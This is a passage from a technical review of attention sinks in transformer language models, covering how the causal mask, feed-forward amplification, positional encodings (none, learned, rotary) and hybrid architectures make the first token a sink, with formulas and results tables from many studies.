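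GPT-2 and Llama differ most clearly in how they detect the first token. In the Llama models that Peng and colleagues studied, feed-forward networks also amplify the first token's hidden state, but the amplified signal comes from the causal mask. Kiya and colleagues found that the BOS token and the first position each contribute to the sink in rotary models. A method that removes sinks by altering one component of a trained model may therefore work in GPT-2 but fail in Llama.

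The mask may also explain why GPT-2 uses p(1) and not some other vector. Every later token can attend to the first, and p(1) always accompanies that token, so it is a natural place to build a sink, even if the finished model no longer needs the mask to find it. The swaps show which vector the trained model depends on, but Ran-Milo and colleagues did not study how training produced the circuit.

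## Models with no positional encoding: how the causal mask marks the first position

The small NoPE model that Gu and colleagues trained had a sink at position 1 in 20.35% of its heads. Unlike GPT-2, it had no position vectors, and the test texts had no BOS token, so it could identify the first token only through the causal mask.

### Word order with and without a mask

A bidirectional transformer with no position encoding can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". With one token per word, every token can attend to every other, so the query for "bites" is compared with the same three keys in both sentences. The order of the keys doesn't affect the calculation, so each word gets the same weight and the weighted average is the same. This is also true for "dog" and "man", so each word enters the second layer with the same hidden state in both sentences, and likewise for every later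 layer.

With a causal mask, "dog" in "dog bites man" attends only to itself. In "man bites dog", it attends to "man", "bites" and itself, so its attention output is a mixture of three values. After one layer, the hidden state of "dog" differs between the two sentences, although its input embedding contained no positional information.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained bidirectional and causal models with and without positional encodings. The bidirectional models, which learned to fill in hidden words, had a perplexity of 147.18 without an encoding and about 4 with learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors or ALiBi. The encoding made little difference in causal models with 1.3 billion parameters, where perplexity was 13.10 without one, 13.05 with learned vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. ALiBi's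 advantage over no encoding was 2.2 points in causal models with 125 million parameters but only 0.6 points in those with 1.3 billion.

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself in every layer. Gu and colleagues point out that the token's hidden state at any depth therefore depends only on its embedding, as if it had passed through a stack of feed-forward networks. Attention does change this hidden state but adds no information from other tokens, so *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) slightly overstates the point when it describes the first token as never updated by attention.

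### How averaging shortens the attention output

Peng and colleagues used a simple model to work out how mixing affects the length, or norm, of an attention output. They assume that all value vectors have length one and point in broadly similar directions, as if they lay on the surface of a cone. Let u be a vector of length one along the cone's axis, and let a be the cosine between each value and the axis. The value of token j is then:

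v(j) = a u + √(1 − a²) s(j)

Here s(j) is the token-specific part, a unit vector perpendicular to the axis, with a random direction drawn independently for each token. The dot product of a value with itself is 1. Two different values share only the part along the axis, so their dot product is a² on average.

A token at position t has an attention output of w(1)v(1) + … + w(t)v(t), where the w's are its attention weights. Squaring this sum gives one term for every pair of tokens. Let S be the sum of the squared weights, w(1)² + … + w(t)². The pairs that match a token with itself contribute S. Since the weights sum to 1, the remaining pairs have a total weight of 1 − S, and they contribute a² times that amount:

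expected squared norm = S + a²(1 − S) = a² + (1 − a²)S

At position 1, the only weight is 1, so S is 1 and so is the norm, whatever the value of a. At any later position, S is below 1 unless a single token receives all the attention. If attention is even, S is 1/t. With a = 0.5, the squared norm is then 0.25 + 0.75/t:

| Position | Sum of squared weights (S) | Norm of the output | Cosine between output and axis |
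|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The attention weights always sum to 1, so the part along the axis is 0.5 at every position and only the token-specific parts cancel out. The norm falls fastest at the start, by 0.21 from position 1 to position 2 and by another 0.28 over the next 62 positions. If all the values were identical, a would be 1 and the norm would be the same at every position, which is why a NoPE model attends evenly to a text made of one repeated token.

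Peng and colleagues compared this prediction with the first layer of three Llama models, using texts without a BOS token. The last row below gives the cone model's values for a = 0.5 and even attention.

| Model | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 5 | Position 17 | Position 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
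| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cone model | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The norms fall with position in all three models, as predicted, but the first drop is much smaller than in the cone model. From position 1 to position 2, the norm drops by 6% in the two larger models and by only 1% in the smallest. Uneven attention could explain this. If the second token gave 90% of its attention to one token, its norm in the cone model would be 0.93 instead of 0.79.

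A 1% difference in average norm is too small to distinguish the first token from the second when norms also vary from word to word. Yet most heads in Llama-3.2-1B have a sink at position 1 even without a BOS token, so the model probably uses more than the total norm. It may combine information from many heads. The first token's output is unmixed in every head, whereas a later token may attend to a single token in some heads but rarely in all of them.

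All three Llama models use rotary encoding, which leaves the values unchanged, so the averaging should work the same way in a NoPE model. Peng and colleagues didn't test a NoPE model, so the claim that these models use this signal is an inference.

### How a feed-forward network can turn the difference into a sink

The feed-forward network has to respond to the first token and ignore the rest. It can't use the norm directly, because the model first normalises each hidden state to a standard length. But normalisation preserves proportions, and these also differ between positions. In the cone model, the normalised component along the axis is the cosine in the last column of the first table, which is 0.50 at position 1, 0.63 at position 2 and 0.98 at position 64.

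A single unit in the network could subtract this component from 0.6 and set negative results to zero, giving an output of 0.1 at position 1 and zero everywhere else. The unit's outgoing weights could then multiply this output by a large fixed vector, adding the result to the first token's hidden state only. The same principle applies in a real network, though the task is harder because the hidden state also contains the word's embedding and attention is not even.

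Once the fixed vector dominates the hidden state, the key at position 1 is nearly the same in every text, as in GPT-2. Training can then adjust the queries to give that key a high score.

Peng and colleagues' description of the signal doesn't match their own formula. They argue that mixing makes any shared direction less consistent at later positions, while the first token's output keeps its direction. In the cone model, mixing instead brings later outputs closer to the shared axis. A feed-forward network could detect either difference but would need different weights for each. The measured norms don't show which difference real models use.

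*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the mask, namely that it forces attention sinks into existence before training. The argument starts from a model in which every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, with no other route for information between layers. It then calculates how much each part of the input influences the end of the text. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, its influence after H layers is:

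influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the influence is 1 everywhere. With three layers, it is 10.6 at a point 1% of the way through the text and 0.24 at the midpoint. Early tokens have more influence because their information can reach the end through many intermediate tokens as well as directly.

The first token can have a strong influence without being an attention sink. The calculation assumes even attention, so the token at position t gives the first token a weight of only 1/t, and no head has a sink. The mask makes the first token different from the start of training, but the model has to learn to send attention there. In the main training run by Gu and colleagues, which used rotary encoding, the sink appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 steps.

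### Recognising the first position and counting the others

A model can have a sink at position 1 without representing whether another token is at position 40 or 41. Most research on position in NoPE models concerns this harder problem of counting positions.

Haviv and colleagues tested how much position information their 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE model contained. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to predict a token's position, out of 1,024, from its hidden state. The predictions matched a random baseline in the first layer but became informative within four layers. By the middle of the model, they were about as accurate as predictions from the model with learned position vectors. They became less precise further into the text.

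The first layer may already mark position 1 despite its poor result. Haviv and colleagues averaged the error over all positions, so recognizing one position perfectly would barely change the score.

Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the NoPE model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on word order, although it might track which tokens are near each other without counting from the start. They conjecture that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens come before each position.

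Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that let a NoPE transformer count exactly. The text begins with a BOS token, and one head attends evenly to all available tokens. The head's value is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for any other, so its output at position t is 1/t, which a feed-forward network can convert to t. The construction does not show that training leads to this solution. It also assumes that the model can recognise the first token by the BOS token's distinct embedding.

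Chi and colleagues (2023) proposed a signal that doesn't need a BOS token. They suggested that the variance of a hidden state's coordinates decreases with position because later tokens average over more values, as Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) explain in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. The variance is essentially a measure of the norm, so this is the same effect as in the cone model. If the values are unrelated (a = 0) and attention is even, the squared norm is 1/t. It halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501. This makes the first position easy to recognise and later ones hard to tell apart, which fits the pattern Haviv and colleagues found.

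Zuo and colleagues argue that variance alone is not enough. They trained six-layer NoPE models with 10.6 million parameters on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. Before training, the norms of the hidden states tended to fall steadily with position. After training, this pattern was much less regular, and it was reversed in the last layer of one model.

Their alternative is the similarity between hidden states. Tokens at positions 63 and 64 average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their attention outputs should be very similar. If attention is even and the values are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions i and j (i < j) is √(i/j). This gives 0.99 for positions 63 and 64, but 0.71 for positions 1 and 2. The first token therefore resembles the token after it less than any later token does.

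To test the idea, Zuo and colleagues compared each token with pairs of earlier ones and recorded how often the nearer token had the more similar hidden state. For the embeddings, the figure was close to the 50% expected by chance. After the first layer, it was 97% to 99% in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones, depending on the task. It was still 76% to 85% in the last layer of the trained models. The pattern disappeared when the initial weights were unusually large, but it held under common settings.

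These experiments used short inputs and very small models, so they don't settle how large NoPE models track position. The disagreement matters little for the sink, because averaging produces both the fall in variance and the similarity between neighbours, and both effects separate position 1 from position 2 more sharply than any later pair of adjacent positions.

### Jamba: strong sinks without an encoding in the attention layers

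There appears to be no published sink rate for a large transformer that gets position information from the causal mask alone, so the evidence at larger scale comes from hybrids, which combine attention with other kinds of layers.

Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of 88.48% in Jamba-v0.1 and 87.88% in Jamba-1.5 Mini, two AI21 Labs models with 52 billion parameters each, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Only 4 of the 32 layers in each model use attention, so the sink rates cover only the heads in those four. The other 28 are Mamba layers, which process tokens one after another and carry information forward in a running state. Most of the attention heads had a clear sink at the first token, apart from several in the third attention layer.

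In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) cite Jamba as evidence that the attention layers of a hybrid don't need an explicit position encoding. Jamba's high sink rates therefore arise without rotary encoding or position vectors, but they aren't evidence that the causal mask is sufficient, because the Mamba layers also carry information about order.

A simpler relative of Mamba, linear attention, shows how such a layer can mark the first token. It stores information in a matrix M, which it updates at each token:

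M(t) = F(t) M(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

The factor F(t) controls how much of the old state remains in the new state M(t), and the output is q(t) M(t). The state is empty before the first token, so the output at position 1 is the dot product of q(1) and k(1), multiplied by v(1). This output contains only the first token's value, as it does in ordinary attention with a causal mask. From position 2 onwards, the state can also contain information from earlier tokens. Jamba's attention layers may therefore receive hidden states in which Mamba layers have already marked the first token.

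A study of other hybrids suggests that the layers before full attention do help create the sink. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed the token that received the most attention, usually the first. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they traced one coordinate of that token from layer to layer. Layer 11, which uses linear attention, wrote a very large value to that coordinate. Layer 12, which uses full attention, then gave the token a disproportionate share of its attention and cancelled most of that value.

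The timing was consistent across texts. In ten models with the same spacing of attention layers, the sink token's activation peaked immediately before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases. When Su, Sun and colleagues trained models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with that layer. They found the same pattern in 12 released models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

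The large values also affect performance. In six hybrids, setting the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before every full-attention layer reduced average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.63% to 29.43%. Zeroing four random coordinates instead, which was tested in two models, left accuracy close to normal. These experiments explain how a hybrid can prepare a token to receive attention, but they compare activations rather than sink rates with and without a position encoding.

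### Hybrids with rotary and NoPE attention

Models that contain both rotary and NoPE attention allow a more direct comparison, because both kinds of head learn from the same data. Peng and colleagues cite one such result from *RoPE to NoPE and Back Again* (Yang et al., 2025). In hybrids that alternate full attention with sliding-window attention, the full-attention layers had a sink at position 1 whether or not they used rotary encoding, while the sliding-window layers had none.

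A sliding window lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so tokens beyond the first window cannot attend to the first token. On this evidence, access to the first token matters more for the sink than rotary encoding does.

Gu and colleagues found a related pattern in small rotary models they trained with sliding windows. Tokens whose windows still included position 1 had a sink there, but later tokens had no sink at the earliest token in their window, whose attention output is a mixture of the tokens before it. Being the earliest available token is therefore not enough to make a token a sink, which supports the view that the unmixed output at position 1 helps to mark it as one.

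More recently, Liu and colleagues trained models with 376 million and 776 million parameters in which half the heads in every layer used rotary encoding and half used none. All heads had access to the full text. They classified heads as "streaming" if they attended mainly to the initial sink and recent tokens, and as "retrieval" if they also attended to distant tokens.

Rotary heads were more often classified as streaming heads, and NoPE heads as retrieval heads. The NoPE heads also had higher attention entropy, meaning they spread their attention more evenly. This suggests that they have weaker sinks, but the classification can't establish it, because a retrieval head may also have a sink. The entropy values could rule out sinks in some heads. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a head that gives one token 30% of its attention, the usual threshold for a sink, can reach at most about 77% of the maximum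 entropy. A head well above that level therefore can't count as a sink head by that threshold.

Weaker sinks in these NoPE heads would be consistent with the similar sink rates found in separately trained rotary and NoPE models. In a model with both kinds of head, the rotary heads may cover recent tokens and the sink while the NoPE heads search the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues found that as the share of NoPE heads rose, some of them spread their attention more widely and became worse at finding the relevant token. A head's behaviour in a hybrid therefore depends on the other heads as well as on its own encoding.

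## Rotary models: what marks the first token

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and most other recent open models use rotary encoding. It doesn't mark the first token on its own, because it makes attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens.

The first token's own rotation has no effect on its hidden states. The causal mask lets this token attend only to itself, so softmax turns its score s into exp s / exp s = 1, whatever s is. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values, so the attention output at position 1 is the same at every angle. This holds in every layer, so the first token would have the same hidden states if it were rotated for position 40 or 5,000.

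*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* supports this argument with measurements on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It estimates how much a token's absolute position affects attention beyond what distance explains. Switching off the rotation made this effect two to three times as large, so rotation partly hides absolute position instead of supplying it. Removing the causal mask reduced the effect to 9–35% of its usual size. Neither change involved retraining, so some of the difference may come from running the models under conditions they weren't trained for.

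### Changing the first key's rotation

Kiya and colleagues tested the role of rotation in five models, using 64-token passages without a BOS token. They rotated the first token's key as if it were at a random position from 2 to 64 and changed nothing else.

| Model | Sink rate at position 1, normal rotation | Sink rate at position 1, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.05% | 92.73% |
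| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.18% | 91.33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.73% | 79.31% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.37% | 75.47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.43% | 15.25% |

The sink barely changed in four of the models and grew in Mistral, which has almost no sink without its BOS token. The test is demanding for the later tokens because it puts them in a situation that never occurs in a causal model's training. If the first key has the rotation for position 40, the query at position 10 scores it as if it were 30 places ahead.

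The change can't affect the first token's own hidden states, because its attention weight on itself is 1 at any angle. The experiment therefore shows that later tokens can use the first token as a sink even when its key isn't at its usual distance. Rotation still has some effect on how much attention they send it. At a stricter threshold of 0.5, the sink rate fell from 61.13% to 52.90% in Qwen2-7B and from 81.18% to 77.49% in Llama-3.2-3B. Kiya and colleagues changed only the key's rotation and acknowledge that they didn't test effects on the query side.

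### Making a later token attend only to itself

If the unmixed attention output marks the first token, giving another token an unmixed output should turn it into a sink. Kiya and colleagues did this to token 16 by setting its attention weight to 1 on itself and 0 on all earlier tokens. Later tokens could still attend to any token before them.

| Model | Sink rate at position 16, unchanged | Forced in all layers | Forced in the first three layers | Forced in the first layer |
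|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73% | 83.97% | 77.24% | 2.41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12% | 74.24% | 66.70% | 13.10% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 50.85% | 47.37% | 0.36% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00% | 47.03% | 42.96% | 44.43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.73% | 15.09% | 13.96% | 13.85% |

Token 16 became a sink in every model, although only weakly in Mistral. Forcing self-attention in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while forcing it in three middle or three late layers produced none. The models therefore identify the first token early, but not all in the same layer. Forcing self-attention in the first layer alone was almost sufficient in Pythia but had very little effect in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

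The new sink shares attention with the old one. In Llama-2-7B, position 1 kept a sink rate of 91.64% at the usual threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, which two sinks can hardly both pass, the rate for position 1 fell from 88.19% to 53.56%, and position 16 reached only 0.95%. The forced token is therefore a somewhat weaker sink than the real first token.

Kiya and colleagues also produced sinks at positions 8 and 32, and in mathematical word problems and web text. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same method to make the 11th token a sink in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

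Forced self-attention changes both where the token attends and what its output contains. Kiya and colleagues argue that the content matters. In a text made of one repeated word, every output is unmixed even when attention is spread evenly, and Llama-3.2-3B develops massive activations at every position.

### Almost any token can hold the first position

If the mask marks the first token, it should do so whatever that token is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary token first in the input to seven Llama and Qwen models and checked for massive activations. At least 98.4% of the tokens developed them in each model, including 99.77% in Llama-3-8B and 99.93% in Qwen3-8B. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in first position were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed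 from their random initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in training.

A similar test on Qwen3-8B measured attention directly instead of massive activations. It put each vocabulary token in the first position of 32 texts of 512 tokens. Most tokens received an average attention close to 0.56 over all layers, but a few received much more or less.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* concludes instead that the sink is tied to a particular token and not to the position. It reports that replacing BOS with a random uncommon token in Llama-3.2-1B removed the sink, leaving less than 0.05 average attention even in the head that attended to that token most. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Peng and colleagues, who found a sink at position 1 in 79.49% of the same model's heads on ordinary text without BOS. It also conflicts with the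 paper's own finding that when BOS moved to a later position, the ordinary token now in first place still received up to 0.59. The value below 0.05 might come from a layer in which the sink has not yet formed. The vocabulary-wide tests cover far more tokens and models, and they favour position as the explanation.

A sink can form on nearly any first token, but its output can still carry some information about which token it was. The same paper tested Qwen2.5-3B on 300 versions of a text that differed only in their first token. In two heads that attend almost entirely to position 1, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the head's output.

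### From a small difference to a very large one

The mask creates only a small difference at first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm of the first layer's attention output falls by about a third over the first 65 positions. Feed-forward networks then turn this difference into massive activations.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, described this process in two stages. In Llama-2-7B, attention in the first layer moves the hidden states of first tokens into a different region from those of later tokens. Unit 912 in the first feed-forward network is enough to separate the two groups perfectly. In the second layer, a few units respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state. When they set the output of those units to zero, the hidden state became much shorter, which is good evidence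 that the units cause its increase in length. They found similar circuits in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

Peng and colleagues traced the process through the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using texts without BOS. They projected the hidden states into two dimensions to find where first tokens formed a separate cluster. The cluster was visible before the second layer's feed-forward network. When they subtracted the output of one attention head that obscured it, the cluster appeared earlier, inside the first layer's feed-forward network. The second layer's feed-forward network then lengthened the first token's hidden state and turned it towards nearly the same direction in every text. From the third layer on, the sink rate was almost the same with BOS (95.39%) as without it (95.35%).

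The projections show that the information is available at a given point, but not that the next network uses it. The ablations by Yona and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the amplification step, and the forced self-attention experiments provide stronger evidence for the role of the mask.

#### What the amplifying units compute

Models like Llama use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. Each unit has two weight vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u. It takes the dot product of each with the normalised hidden state h, passes the first through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

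unit(h) = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the first token's inputs to the amplifying network in Llama-2-7B are in that range, and that g and u are nearly parallel in the units that matter. The product is then close to a square. For each coordinate k that develops a massive activation, the network's output is roughly:

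output(k) ≈ λ(k) (s · h)²

Here s is a unit vector and λ(k) is a large constant. Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output, so a moderate difference in alignment becomes a large difference in size. The direction s is almost the same for all the affected coordinates, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Li and colleagues found one such unit, number 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, with exceptionally large weights. The first token opens its gate and strongly activates it, while later tokens barely activate it. Its outgoing weights are close to zero for most coordinates but large for a few, especially coordinate 2533. After the next layer normalises the first token's hidden state, that coordinate is still about 260 times the average magnitude. The token's key in each head is therefore almost a fixed multiple of one row of the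 key matrix, whatever the word. In many heads, nearly all queries have a positive dot product with that key.

#### Why the large state lasts

A large hidden state is also hard to turn. Peng and colleagues show this with the normalisation that Llama applies before each attention and feed-forward step, leaving out its trained weights. It divides a hidden state x by r, the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose training changes x by a small amount δ. The part of δ parallel to x only rescales x, and normalisation removes it. The part perpendicular to x, written δ⊥, changes the normalised state by approximately:

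change ≈ δ⊥ / r

If the state becomes 100 times as large, the same change turns its direction only a hundredth as far. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why the sink's direction stays stable during training. The same relation also explains why the direction stays stable from layer to layer, since each layer adds an output of ordinary size to a very large state.

### Norm, variance or direction?

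The papers agree that the causal mask creates the first token's mark and that feed-forward networks usually amplify it, but they describe the mark differently. Peng and colleagues call it a difference in norm when they derive their formula, and a stable direction elsewhere. Li and colleagues argue that it is variance, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that it is alignment with the direction s.

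Li and colleagues fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B and measured how much each coordinate of the attention output varied from one text to another. This variance was highest at position 1 and fell sharply over the next positions, as expected from averaging. The difference between positions remained after the heads' outputs were mapped back to the hidden state.

To separate variance from norm, they edited the attention output o of the 11th token in two ways. With μ as the average value vector over many random tokens, and λ now standing for the strength of the edit, the versions were:

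amplified deviation: μ + λ(o − μ)

scaled output: λo

Amplifying the deviation turned the token into a sink, and a larger λ made the sink stronger. Scaling the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink.

The cone model from the NoPE section, which splits each value into a shared part and a token-specific part, shows what the two edits do. At position 16, even attention preserves the shared part and shrinks the token-specific part by a factor of √16 = 4. Both edits below restore the norm to 1, but they need different factors to do so:

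| Attention output | Shared part | Token-specific part | Norm | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Position 16 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Position 16, scaled by 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Position 16, deviation amplified by 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Scaling restores the output's length but not the balance between its shared and token-specific parts, whereas amplifying the deviation restores both. The experiment is therefore good evidence against norm alone as the signal, but weaker evidence for variance. Variance is defined across many texts, and a network processing one text receives only one vector. The network can detect the balance between the shared and token-specific parts of that vector, which is reflected in the vector's direction.

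In their other main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models of 152 million parameters that rescaled every head's output to a standard size before combining the heads. This removed the difference in norm between positions, and the sink largely disappeared. That could mean that norm marks the first token, but the rescaling also makes a sink less useful. A head normally attends to a short value vector when it has nothing to add, and the rescaling would stretch its small output back to full size. The sink may have disappeared for that reason, even if the model could still recognise the first token.

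The accounts based on variance and on direction are more similar than they seem. The average of a quantity's square across texts equals the square of its average plus its variance. A unit that computes (s · h)² therefore produces a larger output, on average, for tokens whose states vary more along s, even if their average along s is the same.

However, variance alone can't explain why the first token is amplified so reliably. If first tokens were only spread more widely around zero along s, many would have a small component along s and wouldn't develop massive activations. Yet over 98% of the vocabulary does develop them when placed first. So first tokens must already differ from later ones in a consistent direction by the time the amplifying network acts.

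Averaging alone doesn't produce such a shift. If attention ignored content, the average attention output would be the same at every position, and so would its average component along any fixed direction. This leaves a gap in the explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. They attribute the alignment to the fixed linear map that attention applies to the first token, but later tokens' outputs are mixtures of vectors that went through the same heads. Something else has to turn the difference in mixing into a consistent shift. It could be normalisation, which changes the relative size of the shared part, heads that select particular tokens, or the first feed-forward network, which would fit the unit that Yona and colleagues found there. The most likely account is therefore that early computation converts the difference in mixing into a fixed direction, which a later network amplifies. No experiment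 has yet followed the conversion step by step.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for direction in Qwen3-4B. After dividing by r, the model multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight. Before layer 7, this step gave the first token and the others similar norms. In layer 7, it gave the first token a much larger norm because that token's direction put more of its state in coordinates with large weights. The feed-forward network then increased the norm enormously. From there on, the first token's state pointed the same way for different inputs, although Qwen3-4B has no BOS token.

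### Differences in depth and design

The two-layer circuit is specific to some Llama models. The massive activations appear in layer 7 of both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues place the amplification in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5-7B. The mark must therefore persist for several layers in these models before a network amplifies it. That would explain why forcing self-attention in the first three layers was enough to create a sink in the closely related Qwen2-7B.

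Some sinks form before the massive activations. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ran 50 prompts through a Qwen3 model and recorded the first layer in which at least half the heads had a sink at position 1. This was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for the other 40. The activations jumped at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, so the jump can't have caused the sinks that formed at layer 3.

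Yang and Song looked for an earlier sign of the sink in the hidden states of all tokens together. They measured how the variation between tokens was distributed over different directions, and compared prompts at the same layer of the same model. These measurements improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer, raising average precision (maximum 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. The clearest signal for individual prompts came two to three layers before the sink. Editing this distribution weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

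Training experiments confirm that a model can develop a sink without the usual amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one component at a time:

| Change | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Replace each feed-forward network with one linear layer | 58.9% | 688 |
| Replace feed-forward networks with more attention layers | 73.9% | 637 |
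| Add a normalisation step after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalise only queries and keys on the input side | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 |

The exact rates are not very informative, since changing only the learning rate moved the baseline's rate between 18.6% and 51.5%. But every version had a substantial sink, including the one with no feed-forward networks and those with activations far below the usual thousands. Norm, variance and direction may therefore matter to different degrees in different designs. For example, the last model in the table never rescales hidden states to a standard length, so its later layers could detect a difference in norm more directly.

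Peng and colleagues went further and marked the first token themselves. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, they reserved 16 coordinates of the hidden state for the first token. Before every layer, they set the first token's other coordinates to zero, and set those 16 to zero for every other token. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink rate was 71% to 77%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 33% to 68% in ordinary models. The first token's hidden states were also much smaller than usual. After 100 billion tokens, the sink rates were closer, at 93% with the mark and 86% without it. Marking the first token therefore made the sink form sooner and reduced the model's reliance on massive activations.

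## Rotary models: how distant queries still reach the first token

After the early layers of a rotary model amplify the first token, its hidden state is nearly the same in every text. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) finds that, after normalisation, the sink token's state in Llama-2-7B barely varies until layer 31. The token's key before rotation is therefore nearly constant too. But rotary encoding rotates each query relative to that key by an angle that grows with distance, so an attention score that is high at 10 tokens could be low at 5,000.

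### How far each pair turns

The score is the sum of what the rotated pairs of coordinates contribute. For a pair with frequency ω and a distance of d tokens, the contribution is:

contribution(d) = |q| |k| cos(φ − ωd)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key within that pair, and φ is the angle between them before rotation. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, and pair c has the frequency:

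ω(c) = base^(−2(c−1)/128)

The default base is 10,000, while Llama 3 uses 500,000. A full circle is about 6.28 radians.

| Pair | Base 10,000: radians per token | Turn over 2,000 tokens | Base 500,000: radians per token | Turn over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 17 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.038 | 3,761 |
| 33 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0014 | 141 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.000053 | 5.3 |
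| 64 | 0.000115 | 0.23 | 0.0000025 | 0.25 |

With base 10,000, the fastest pair rotates 318 times over 2,000 tokens, so its contribution swings between positive and negative and can't give the first token a steady advantage. The slowest pair turns only 0.23 radians over that distance, so if its query and key start out aligned, it keeps 97% of its contribution (cos 0.23 ≈ 0.97). With base 500,000, the slowest pair keeps the same share over 100,000 tokens.

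A model can keep a sink at long range by putting the sink's advantage into the slow pairs, not only the slowest one. With base 10,000, 14 of the 64 pairs turn by less than a quarter circle over 2,000 tokens. With base 500,000, 10 pairs do so over 100,000 tokens.

### A short key at a favourable angle

Gu and colleagues measured the rotated queries and keys in Llama-3-8B. The first token's key is much shorter than the others, which on its own would make its scores small. But its angle to the queries is small, and the large cosine more than offsets the short length.

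The apostrophe head described earlier, from Gemma 7B, shows how this can work over thousands of tokens. It attends to the BOS token by default. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) traced this default to one slow pair, the 119th of 128, which turns about 0.0002 radians per token. Within that pair, nearly all queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3), ordinary keys are close to (11.2, −3.5), and the BOS key is (−2.5, 1.3). Without rotation, the pair contributes +24.9 to the score of BOS and −85.5 to that of any other token.

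Over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the pair turns by roughly a quarter circle. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is stable within that length but should fail in long enough texts. Rotating their vectors with the formula above shows when:

| Distance in tokens | Turn in radians | Contribution to BOS | Contribution to an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.9 | −85.5 |
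| 4,000 | 0.82 | 33.8 | −140.4 |
| 8,000 | 1.64 | 21.1 | −105.8 |
| 12,000 | 2.46 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| 16,000 | 3.29 | −28.0 | 100.7 |

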